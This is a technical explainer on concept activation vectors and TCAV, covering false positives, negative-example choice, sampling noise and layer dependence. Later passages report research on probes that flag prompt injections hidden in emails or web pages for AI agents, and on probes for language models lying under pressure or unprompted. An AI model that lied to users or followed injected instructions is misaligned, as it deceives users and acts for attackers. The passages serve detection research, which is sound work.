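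Pfau and colleagues tried both tests on pairs that they expected to be unrelated, colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. The standard TCAV procedure found a significant effect in every layer of GoogLeNet they tested, and RCAV found none after correction for multiple tests. RCAV also replaces the derivative with a larger step, so they measured the effect of each change separately, using the shark images and no correction. With the derivative, the t-test gave 100% false positives and the permutation test gave 60%. With the larger step, the t-test gave 93% and the permutation test gave 13%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the permutation test. Calling a result a false positive relies on the researchers' intuition about which pairs are unrelated, since nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores colour when it recognises aprons.

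### Checks against known answers

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in an experiment where they had some independent evidence of what the network used. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption inside each one. In the cleanest version of the data, a picture of a cab always carried the word "cab". In the others, each caption had a set chance of being a random word instead, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on a version with a different chance of a random caption. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

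For an approximate ground truth, they measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which should stay high if the network had relied on the picture and fall if it had relied on the caption. They then trained one CAV for each class's pictures and another for its captions. For the caption CAV, they used images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, accuracy without captions was high in all four networks, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high too. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the picture. As caption noise increased, accuracy without captions rose, and so did the score for the picture concept. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for two of the networks. From the maps, people correctly identified which concept mattered more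 only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

This is good evidence that TCAV can track a large difference in what networks rely on, but it covers only a few classes and four networks, and the match between the two sets of curves was judged by eye. The ground truth is also indirect, because a network that can classify a cab without its caption may still use the caption when there is one.

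*Cause and Effect* (2021) reported a much worse result from a similar experiment. It used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on captioned pictures in which no dog had the caption "cat". That caption should therefore count against the class "dog", but the directional derivative was positive for every sample.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades the eye disease diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which fits this result, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1. They did not directly test whether the model's use of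 aneurysms caused the errors.

### What counting signs leaves out

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose a class has five images with sensitivities of 0.28, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and −3. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8, which suggests that the concept supports the class. But the mean is −0.54, because the negative sensitivity is about ten times the size of the four positive ones combined.

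Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the magnitudes of the sensitivities instead of their signs. Schrouff and colleagues explain that signs are used because sensitivities have no natural scale, so we can't tell in advance whether 0.28 is large. Using signs makes the score jump when a sensitivity crosses zero. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that inputs with zero sensitivity can keep the score varying between runs even as the CAV stabilizes. An exact zero also counts as not positive. The brightness probe in the first section had zero sensitivity for every image, so its TCAV score is 0, the same as for a concept that always counts against the class.

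*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard count with a smooth one. Each input contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and α controls the steepness. A sensitivity near zero contributes about a half, a large negative one contributes nearly 0, and a large positive one contributes nearly 1. For the five images above, α = 1 gives a score of 0.43, α = 100 gives 0.70, and the score approaches 0.8 as α grows.

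The result depends on α. For a single input, Schnoor and colleagues recommend setting α to one divided by the standard deviation of the sensitivity across different samples of training images. Under their assumptions, each contribution is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. This handles uncertainty about the sign well, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the standard deviation were 0.001 for all five images, even the sensitivity of 0.005 would count as almost certainly positive, and the score would return to 0.8.

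### Steps of a finite size

A derivative describes the output's response only to very small changes in the activation. In the example with h(a) = 3a₁ − a₂², the image at (1, 0.5) had a sensitivity of 1. A step of length 2 along the CAV leads to (2.2, 2.1) and lowers the output from 2.75 to 2.19, whereas extrapolating from the derivative would give a rise of 2. A step of length ε changes the output by exactly ε − 0.64ε², which is negative for any step longer than about 1.56.

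Schrouff and colleagues describe a related problem, saturation. The derivative can be positive whether moving further along the concept would raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92. Their alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity, adds up the derivative along a path from a baseline activation to the actual one and multiplies by how far the path moves along the CAV. If the baseline differs from the actual activation only along the CAV, the result is the output at the actual activation minus the output at the baseline, which has less of the concept component.

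Schrouff and colleagues applied the integrated measure to the class "basketball" in EfficientNet-B3, an image classifier, using a white image as the baseline. The ordinary TCAV scores were 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, and also high for the players' perceived race (0.91) and gender (0.85). With the integrated measure, the ball had the largest effect, followed by the hoop, and the effects of race and gender were indistinguishable from those of directions fitted to shuffled labels. They caution that this does not prove the model unbiased.

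RCAV takes a single larger step: it adds α times the unit CAV to the activation, usually with α = 10, runs the rest of the network, and records the change in the class's probability. Pfau and colleagues tested this on microscope images of lymph nodes, using a network trained on data in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue. They measured the network's sensitivity to contrast in each image by changing the contrast by 3% and running the network again. They then checked how often each method correctly ranked two images by this sensitivity. RCAV was right for 92% of pairs and TCAV's derivative for 45%, where guessing would give 50%. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, the figures were 64% and 53%. They found that the texture change moved activations in less consistent directions, which limits any method that uses a single vector.

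Their own results on step size cast doubt on their explanation that the derivative fails because of nonlinearity. RCAV still ordered 81% of pairs correctly with a step of 0.1, which changed the probability by only 0.00002 on average. Increasing the step to 1 and then to 10 multiplied the average change by ten each time, as we would expect if the response were close to linear over this range. A derivative of the same quantity should therefore have done nearly as well as the small step. The derivative more likely failed because TCAV conventionally uses the logit, while RCAV and the ground truth both measure changes in probability. Equal changes in the logit produce very different changes in probability, depending on how confident the network already is.

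### From the vector to the concept

Even an exact measurement of the response to v measures sensitivity to the concept only if v points in the direction in which the concept shifts the activations. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the concept shifted only h₁, the mean difference was along (1, 0), and the best classifier was along (1, −0.8). Suppose the output for some class is h₁ + 2h₂. Adding the concept raises this output, and the sensitivity along the mean difference is 1. Along the classifier's direction, scaled to length one, the sensitivity is −0.47, because the step also lowers h₂. The output is affine, so these sensitivities are the same at every input, and the TCAV score is 1 if the CAV is the mean difference and 0 if it is the classifier's direction.

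The concept may also not correspond to a single direction. *Concept Gradient* (2022) replaces the linear classifier with any differentiable function that predicts the concept, and uses that function's gradient at each input instead of a fixed CAV. For a linear function, the result is the ordinary sensitivity divided by the length of the unscaled weight vector. This is the change in output per unit of concept score instead of per unit of distance.

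We can avoid the vector altogether by changing the concept in the input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present while leaving everything else as it was. This differs from comparing images that happen to have the concept with images that don't, since those may differ in other ways too.

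Goyal and colleagues computed the effect exactly for images they could generate themselves. In one set, the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was whether the bar was red. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class, trained a network on each version, and switched the concept on and off in test images. They also estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images, for use when images can't be edited directly.

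| Images | Concept frequency in the two classes | Causal concept effect | Autoencoder estimate | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Scenes | 95%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
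| Scenes | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance. We can't subtract one column from the other because their scales differ, with no effect being 0 in one and about 0.5 in the other. Within each set of images, the TCAV score never falls as the true effect rises, but this ordering isn't dependable. In another network, trained on bars with frequencies of 90% and 10%, colour had no effect on the output, yet the TCAV score was 1.0, higher than for two of the networks that did use colour.

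Measuring the causal effect requires changing one concept while the others stay fixed, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. Goyal and colleagues also warn that a generative model may learn the same correlations as the classifier, and so also draw a car whenever someone asks it for a bicycle.

People can make the edits when the input is text. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only the verdict on the food, service, noise or ambiance changed, which gave 15,089 texts in all. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict a review's star rating. Changing the verdict on the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

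They then compared these measured effects with the predictions of several explanation methods, including the directional derivatives from TCAV. The best method overall was a simple baseline that finds another review with the desired verdicts and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the other review. TCAV did worse, partly because of the set-up. The baseline is given the change the editor made, while the derivative for "food" is the same whether the edit turns praise into complaint or complaint into praise. *LIBERTy* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for large language models, using texts from a fully specified generating process in which researchers can change one concept and generate the text again.

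## How much does the direction depend on the negative examples?

A linear classifier learns whatever differs between its two sets of examples, so a concept direction depends on the negatives as much as on the concept examples. If the example photographs of stripes mostly show animals and the negatives don't, the direction for stripes points partly towards animals.

### One concept, two contrasts

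In an invented example, a layer has two numbers, one for striping and one for how strongly the photograph shows an animal. The striped animals average (3, 3) and the random photographs average (0, 0). The mean difference is (3, 3), so a step along it adds as much animal as striping. Suppose we keep the network and the striped photographs the same but replace the random photographs with plain-coated animals such as horses and lions, which average (0, 3). The mean difference becomes (3, 0), so a step along it adds only striping.

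The choice of negative examples can determine the result of a sensitivity test. If the output for "dog" equals the animal number and the first direction is scaled to length one, the output's sensitivity along that direction is 0.71 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 1, and the analyst reports that stripes support "dog". The sensitivity along the second direction is zero.

Replacing negative examples whose mean is n with ones whose mean is n′ adds n − n′ to the mean difference. This shift is the same for every concept, so anything unusual about a shared negative set affects every direction fitted against it.

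Many negative sets are mixtures. If half the negatives are plain-coated animals and half are scenes without animals, their mean is (0, 1.5), and the mean difference is (3, 1.5), about 27 degrees from the stripes axis. The Fisher discriminant does better because it accounts for scatter. Suppose the striped animals and both groups of negatives each have variance 1 in both coordinates. The combined negatives then vary more along the animal axis than along the stripes axis, so the discriminant gives the animal axis less weight, and its direction is only 13 degrees off. If the negatives were random photographs that never show animals, they would lack this extra scatter, and the discriminant would stay at 45 degrees.

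### Random, matched, absent and rival negatives

Random images are the usual negative examples because they are easy to collect, but some of them will show the concept. If a share q of them resemble the concept examples, the mean difference keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − q times its former length, but the classifier's measured accuracy also falls. With sets of equal size, even a perfect detector of stripes would have an accuracy of only 1 − q/2, because its correct answers on striped negatives would count as errors.

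Matched negatives resemble the concept examples in everything except the concept. For unwanted cues in image classifiers, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends a simple form of matching, in which all the images used to fit the direction usually come from the same class. If a timestamp appears mostly on melanoma photographs, for example, the negatives would be melanoma photographs without a timestamp, so that the direction doesn't partly represent melanoma.

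The same choice of negative examples arises with text. *CG-Probes* (2026) fits directions for grading patients' queries and pairs each query with a higher-grade one on the same topic. Without the pairing, a probe could predict the grade from the topic, since queries about liver metastases are easy to tell from queries about parking. The method also puts all queries on a topic in the same split (training, validation or evaluation).

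*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) automates the matching by pairing each positive activation with the nearest negative activation in its batch and subtracting, so no one has to list the properties to match on. But the distance is measured over every coordinate, including those that carry the concept, so the method favours negatives that already look somewhat like the concept.

If a dataset has labels for the concept, an analyst can choose negatives from the examples that annotators marked as lacking it. Using these "absent" negatives keeps examples of the concept out of the negative set, but it doesn't match the negatives to the positives on any other property.

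Finally, the negatives can be examples of a rival concept. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV. They suggest it for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs tend to be far from perpendicular. To compare more than two concepts, they pool the others, so the negatives for "striped" are the dotted and meshed textures together. Many of their best-known results use relative CAVs, including the importance of red for fire engines and of "female" for aprons. The fire engine result therefore shows only that red matters more than the colours it was compared with. *ConEx* (2026), a method for mapping which image regions express a concept, still takes its negatives from the other concepts' examples.

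When one concept's examples serve as the negatives for another, swapping the two sets reverses the vector. The two TCAV scores then add up to 1, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, and neither score shows which concept is responsible. Suppose striped textures average (3, 0) and dotted ones (0, 3) on axes for stripes and dots, and the output for "zebra" falls by 2 for each unit of dots and doesn't depend on stripes. The direction for stripes relative to dots is (0.71, −0.71), and the sensitivity along it is 1.41. Stripes get a TCAV score of 1 because dots lower the output.

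Pooling the other concepts' examples as negatives has a similar side effect. With K sets of equal size, the mean difference for each concept is K/(K − 1) times the vector from the overall average to that concept's average, so the mean differences add up to zero. If the concepts' averages are equally far from one another, every pair of directions has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts. This happens even if the network represents the concepts along perpendicular axes, so the negative cosines do not show that the network treats them as opposites.

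### Negatives in a melanoma classifier

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compared random negatives with negatives in which the feature was absent. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma (AUROC 0.91) and fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and vascular structures. Experts had labelled each feature as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. Each concept had 70 images, and they repeated the fit with 30 draws of random negatives.

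With random negatives, the CAVs for medical concepts correctly classified only 50 to 65% of test images, where guessing would give 50%. With absent negatives, accuracy rose to 60 to 75%. For possible confounders such as dark corners and rulers, accuracy was 80 to 90%.

Among the more accurate CAVs, the one for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures and zero or negative similarity with every other concept's CAV. This is surprising because the two concepts are opposites, so one would expect their CAVs to point away from each other. Other opposed pairs often showed the same pattern, which disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the CAVs for opposed concepts are similar because they share a negative set.

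An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first axis represents whether a lesion has streaks, and the second represents how regular they are. Lesions with regular streaks average (3, 1), those with irregular streaks average (3, −1), and those without streaks average (0, 0).

| Negatives | Direction for "regular" | Direction for "irregular" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions without streaks | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
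| Random lesions, a third of each kind | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Lesions with the opposite kind of streaks | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |

When the negative examples are lesions without streaks, the directions for regular and irregular streaks both mostly represent the presence of streaks. Using random lesions as negatives removes part of this shared component, because they include both kinds of streaks. Only the relative CAV isolates regularity, because it is fitted to separate regular streaks from irregular ones.

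Chance differences in the shared negatives would also make the two CAVs similar. Suppose neither concept differed from the negatives, and each average came from 70 images. In a high-dimensional space, the two mean differences would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because both include the error in the negatives' average. Nicolson and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish this from the explanation in the table. Fitting the two CAVs against separate halves of the absent images would distinguish them, because the similarity would persist only if the directions share a meaning.

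The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. They were broadly the same with both kinds of negatives, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nonetheless conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores, because one set is inaccurate and the other does not seem to represent the named concepts. If directions this doubtful can produce plausible scores, a plausible score is weak evidence that a direction represents its named concept.

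### Changing the whole probe dataset

Analysts often take the positive and negative examples from one labelled collection, called the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of changing the probe dataset while keeping the network fixed. They fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once with ADE20k images and once with Pascal images.

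The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08. For "ceiling", the AUROCs were 0.97 and 0.93 and the similarity was 0.27; for "rock", they were 0.93 and 0.83, with a similarity of −0.02.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions disagree because the two collections contain different content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, so the negatives for any other concept include far more dogs in Pascal. The concept examples also differ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. Some of the disagreement may also come from the fitting, since many different vectors can separate the same high-dimensional data. Comparing two CAVs fitted on separate halves of ADE20k would give a baseline for how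 much directions disagree when the examples come from the same collection.

The results of two other methods also depended on which of these collections was used. One method labels each neuron with the concept that activates it most, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels. One neuron was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The other method explains a predicted class with a weighted list of concepts. For a hockey arena, the list began with grandstand, goal and ice rink when Ramaswamy and colleagues used ADE20k, and consisted of plaything and road when they used Pascal. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

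### Sampling noise and the 1/N rule

Even with a fixed source of negatives, the direction changes with each draw. This is sampling noise, and more examples reduce it. They do not reduce the bias that comes from the choice of source. For the mean difference, Schnoor and colleagues give the expected direction as the concept's true average minus the negatives' true average, with covariance

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

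where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the negative and concept activations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. More negatives shrink only the first term.

In the stripes example, suppose the random photographs have a standard deviation of 3 in each coordinate. The average of 50 photographs then has a standard error of 3/√50, or 0.42, in each coordinate, which typically turns the fitted direction by about 6 degrees. With 5,000 photographs, the typical turn falls to about 0.6 degrees, but the direction still varies around 45 degrees because the source contains no more plain-coated animals than before. Noise has a larger effect with a realistic number of dimensions. If a thousand further coordinates vary as much but are unrelated to the concept, the total error with 50 photographs has a length of about 13, compared with a true difference of 4.2, and the fitted direction is about 72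 degrees off.

Wenkmann and Garreau studied the noise from random negatives, keeping the concept examples fixed. This matches common practice, since labelled concept images are scarce (about 50 per concept in a widely used collection) and random ones are easy to get. They proved that the summed variance of the CAV's entries falls as 1/N for penalised logistic regression, where N is the number of random examples. Ten times as many random examples therefore cut the standard deviation to about a third. The proof assumes that the CAV converges to a limit as N grows and that random activations surround the concept's average in every direction. They proved similar results for the mean difference and the SVM.

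Their experiments covered image classifiers, a model that predicts income from census data, language models, and models that combine images and text. For each N from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 CAVs on different draws. The variability fell roughly as 1/N in every setting. As N grows, the CAV converges to a direction that depends on the particular concept images used, so a different 50 striped photographs could give a different direction. Schnoor and colleagues include this second source of noise in their work on α-TCAV by treating both the concept images and the negative examples as random.

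The variance of a single input's sensitivity also falls as 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity to the limiting CAV is zero or close to it. If the limiting sensitivity is exactly zero, a larger N makes the fitted values smaller, but they remain equally likely to be positive or negative.

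These random sign changes don't average out over the class, because every input in a run depends on the same CAV. Suppose 70% of the zebra images always have positive sensitivity, 10% always have negative sensitivity, and the remaining 20% are borderline and change sign together from run to run. The score is then equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, so its standard deviation is 0.1 however many images there are. If the borderline images changed sign independently, the standard deviation for 100 images would be about 0.02.

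Such exact zeros are presumably rare in real networks, but values near zero have the same effect over the range that Wenkmann and Garreau tested. If an input's sensitivity has a standard deviation of σ/√N and a limiting value of σ/20, N must reach 1,600 before that value is two standard deviations from zero. At N = 300, the sensitivity still changes sign often. The levelling off may therefore be temporary in some cases, but an analyst with only 300 images wouldn't benefit from the later improvement.

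Their advice depends on which quantity the analyst needs:

- For a stable direction, for example to steer a model or remove a bias, use the mean difference and as many random examples as possible in one fit.
- For a stable TCAV score, divide the random examples among several independent runs of modest size and average the scores. The variance falls as one over the number of runs.

In the zebra example, averaging 25 runs would lower the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02. However, splitting a fixed supply of random examples across runs also changes what the average measures. An input with a limiting sensitivity of σ/10 comes out positive in about 67% of runs with 20 random examples and in nearly all runs with 2,000, so averaged scores are comparable only if they use the same N. Averaging also does not remove the bias, because every run draws from the same source.

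### Attacks on the vector and on the examples

Someone could exploit CAVs' dependence on the negative examples to produce a misleading explanation. Schnoor and colleagues present an attack as a worst case of this dependence. The attack chooses a target sign for each class and searches for a vector that gives that sign to as many of the class's sensitivity scores as possible. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, they used it to move the scores of three classes up or down.

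The attack alters only the vector in activation space, leaving the concept images and the network unchanged. It doesn't produce negative images that would lead an analyst to that vector. With more dimensions than inputs, vectors with almost any pattern of signs usually exist, for the same reason that a probe can fit arbitrary labels. For the mean difference to point along a chosen vector w, the negatives would have to average μ − cw, where μ is the concept's average and c is a positive number. The attack doesn't test whether any believable set of photographs has that average.

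In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge alter the concept images and leave the negatives unchanged. They change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels so that the image's activation at some layer moves towards a target. In the untargeted version, the target is the average activation of 1,000 random images. If this moves (3, 3) to (0, 0) in the stripes example, the concept examples have the same average as the random negatives, and the mean difference contains only noise. In the targeted version, the target is the average activation for another concept.

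Brown and Kvinge measured the average sensitivity instead of the share of sensitivities that were positive. After the untargeted attack, "scaly" appeared much less important for several kinds of snake, though the size of the drop varied by class and layer. After the targeted attack, pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbles all seemed more important for recognising honeycombs. They repeated the tests with 70 sets of random negatives, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular set. Changes designed for one network also lowered the importance of stripes for zebras in two networks of different designs, at all but one of the layers shown. Adding ordinary random noise to the concept images changed the scores as well. Using more negatives would not prevent these effects, because the corrupted average is that of the concept images.

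### Contrast sets in language models

Researchers working with language can often write the positive and negative examples themselves, but this doesn't guarantee that the two sets differ only in the concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the prompts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and it treats constructing the contrast as a central problem.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) provides the clearest test. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, file or web page for an AI agent to follow. Developers train probes to detect when an agent has just read one. The standard negatives are other moments in the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the positives in their position and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers about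 position and length reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in the same applications, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes.

Kale and Vishwanath then added two kinds of matched negatives. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They kept the layer and the classifier (a penalised logistic regression) fixed. The table shows the share of harmless cases that the probe wrongly flagged, as a median across six models.

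| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Standard and twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Standard, twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each kind of negative mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to break. Twins did little to reduce reliance on formatting, and look-alikes reduced reliance on position less than twins did. No training set contained harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, so the improvement on them carried over to a new kind of case. When Kale and Vishwanath instead added clean examples from other positions in the conversation, false alarms on twins fell only to 45%, so the matching mattered, not only the presence of clean data.

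None of this appeared in the standard evaluation, where all the probes had an AUROC close to 1. The new negatives also led to more missed attacks in applications that the probes had not seen in training. There, the probe trained on all the additions flagged 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probe flagged 95%. It still ranked those attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did, so part of the drop came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

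Probes for deception often use a tighter contrast. The model receives the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, so both sets contain the same statements. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies, and the Gemma comparison covered only three layers but dozens of instruction pairs.

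The default pair asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. On a set of questions where models are under pressure to deny facts they know, the probe from this pair had an AUROC of 0.37, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.70. Over ten test sets, the default pair averaged 0.69, and the best pair for each set averaged 0.80. Natarajan and colleagues chose those best pairs after seeing the results, so 0.80 is an upper limit for this collection of prompts. The positive and negative instructions changed together, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole contrast.

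Some of the difference between deception directions comes from the setting of the examples. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared a direction for lies a model told on instruction with one for lies it told unprompted. Removing the direction that separates the two settings made the two deception directions more similar.

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), two pools of questions gave projected directions that pointed opposite ways, although correct and wrong answers were labelled the same way in both. Each direction was the average, over 80 pairs, of the activation for a correct answer minus the activation for a wrong one. The model gave more probability to the correct answers in one pool and to the wrong answers in the other. A direction labelled "correct" may therefore represent the answer the model was going to give, and an analyst who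 used only questions that the model answers well couldn't distinguish that from correctness.

### Choosing negatives for a question

A concept name such as "striped" leaves the comparison open, so the analyst has to state it before collecting negatives. Different questions about the same concept call for different sets:

| Question | Suitable negatives |
|---|---|
| Does the output respond to stripes on animals? | Plain-coated animals in similar settings |
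| Do stripes matter more than dots? | Dotted examples, reported as a relative result |
| Are the streaks on a lesion regular? | Lesions with irregular streaks |
| Does the network rely on a timestamp? | Images of the same class without one |
| Is this tool output an attack? | Ordinary outputs, clean twins and harmless look-alikes |

Random negatives suit a first look, or a question about how the concept examples differ from typical inputs. For narrower questions, the analyst should list what tends to accompany the concept and include negatives that have each of those things without the concept. Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest that matching negatives on one of these things won't remove shortcuts based on the others. Matched examples may be hard to find, since few photographs show a zebra without stripes, but the analyst can create them by editing inputs. However, matching on something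 that belongs to the concept removes part of the concept from the direction. If every negative for "has streaks" has irregular streaks, the direction can no longer detect streaks.

The same list supplies the test data, such as striped fabric and plain-coated horses. To compare the directions of two concepts, the analyst should fit them against separate samples of negatives, so that they don't share an error. Refitting each direction with a second defensible source of negatives and reporting both results also helps. If the TCAV score is 0.9 with plain-coated animals as negatives and 0.4 with random photographs, a tighter confidence interval around either score won't show which contrast the analyst meant.

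## How much does the direction depend on the layer?

Fitting the same classifier to the same examples gives a different vector at each layer, and sometimes leads to a different conclusion. In one small image classifier, a concept seemed to raise a class's output at one layer and lower it at the next.

### Comparing vectors across layers

In an ordinary image classifier, we usually can't compare two layers' vectors directly. The ResNet-50 layer from the first section outputs 200,704 numbers, and layers in the network's next stage output 100,352, so the dot product between their CAVs isn't defined. Even when two layers are the same size, the fifth number in one comes from a different filter than the fifth number in the other. If a layer only swapped two coordinates, a concept at (1, 0) would move to (0, 1), and the cosine between the two directions would be zero even though the concept hadn't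 changed.

Transformers are different because each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has the same d coordinates at every layer, and a vector that one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. ResNet-50 also adds each block's input to its output, but it sets negative numbers to zero after each addition and changes the size of the activation between stages.

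Layers share coordinates, so the cosine between directions from different layers is meaningful, but a concept's direction can still change from one layer to another. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) at layer 5, and a later block responds to it by adding (0, 2). The mean difference after that block is (1, 2), which is about 63 degrees from the original direction.

### Accuracy by depth

Kim and colleagues measured the held-out accuracy of their CAVs at each layer. For simple concepts such as colours, accuracy was high throughout the network. For objects and people, it rose in later layers, which fits the common view that early layers detect edges and textures and later ones combine them.

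Nicolson and colleagues found much the same with Elements, a set of computer-generated images in which they controlled the colour, shape and texture of every object. Colours were easy to classify at every layer, while shapes and textures were harder to classify at an early layer. The researchers also generated images that score highly along a CAV for "car" at successive layers of ResNet-50. The images for early layers showed box-like forms, and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars. The same photographs may therefore yield a direction for something like boxiness at one layer and for cars at another, though this evidence depends on judging pictures by eye.

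Accuracy sometimes falls in later layers. In the melanoma classifier from the previous section, it fell towards the end of the network for dark corners and dark borders. Nicolson and colleagues think this is because these concepts depend on position in the image, which later layers preserve less well.

### Layer consistency

To say when two layers' vectors are equivalent, Nicolson and colleagues compare what they do to the network. Let f be the computation that turns an activation a at one layer into the activation at a later layer. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if

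f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. Adding v₁ at the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect as adding v₂ at the later one.

They proved that, for a smooth f, this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear part, a constant and a part that repeats whenever the activation moves by v₁. A part that doesn't change along v₁ also counts as repeating, so f can be as nonlinear as we like in other directions. But adding v₁ must change its output in the same way whatever else is in the input, and Nicolson and colleagues think real networks are unlikely to satisfy this.

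The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, shows why. It isn't smooth at zero, so they treat it separately. Suppose v₁ adds 1 to the unit's input:

| Input | Output before | Output after adding 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

No single v₂ matches, because it would have to be 0, 0.5 and 1 at once. Smaller steps don't help, since adding 0.01 still changes nothing at −2 but adds 0.01 at 2.

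Nicolson and colleagues tested how consistent real CAVs are across layers. They moved ResNet-50's activations along the CAV for stripes at one layer, ran the network forward to a later layer, and compared the result with moving the later layer's activations along that layer's own stripes CAV. They also searched for the vector at the later layer that brought the two results closest together. The results still differed with that vector, differed more with the ordinary CAV, and differed most with CAVs fitted to random images. The stripe directions at the two layers are therefore related, but moving along one doesn't have the same effect as moving along the other.

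### Contradictory scores

Inconsistent vectors can produce contradictory TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues tested the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares" in a six-layer network trained on Elements. The scores suggested that crosses support the class at the fourth layer but count against it at the fifth. CAVs for shapes had more than 93% accuracy at each layer tested, so accuracy gave no reason to discard either result. The fourth-layer score is more suspicious because a cross doesn't help an image qualify for this class, but an analyst working with real photographs wouldn't have that information.

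The melanoma classifier had a similar problem. The score for rulers was above the neutral level at one layer and below it at a later one, although the two CAVs' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point.

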